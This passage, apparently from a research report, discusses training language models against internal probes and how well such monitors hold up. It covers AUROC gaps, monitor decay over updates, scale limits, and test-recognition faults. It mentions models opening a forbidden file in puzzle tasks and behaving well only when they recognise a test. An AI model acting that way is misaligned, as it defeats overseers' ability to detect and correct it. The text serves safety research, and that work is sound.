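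The larger language models showed little sign of this. In the harmfulness runs, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same gap as in models trained without any harm penalty. The intervention on the artificial network was harsher because the researchers deleted the direction outright. That network was trained for 6,000 steps, in a single run. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after every step, but for only 30 to 50 steps.

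### Model sizes, tasks and test texts

The probe experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the sycophancy experiments went up to 32 billion. The strongest current models train for far longer and may have more ways to encode a concept. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether their favourable results hold at that scale. They also found that monitors decay at different rates, so a method that looks safe after 50 updates may not be safe after thousands. None of these experiments tested a model that deliberately worked against its monitor.

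Harmful instructions, toxic replies and forbidden file access were good subjects for research because they show up in what a model writes or does, so researchers could check whether behaviour had improved. But the case for training on internals is strongest for faults that don't show up there, such as when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. If the probe's score for such a fault fell, a developer would have no independent way to check whether the model had changed.

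The AUROC tests are also limited because Libon and colleagues, like Fel and colleagues, mostly ran them on fixed texts that the trained model had not written. They show whether the model still represents harm or cheating when it processes those texts, but not whether a probe would catch the model's own remaining lapses. Such lapses are hard to collect once training has worked. When Fel and colleagues moved the Countdown models to a similar task with chess puzzles, those trained with an internal score opened the forbidden file in at most 0.4% of episodes, so a thousand episodes would supply at most about four examples.
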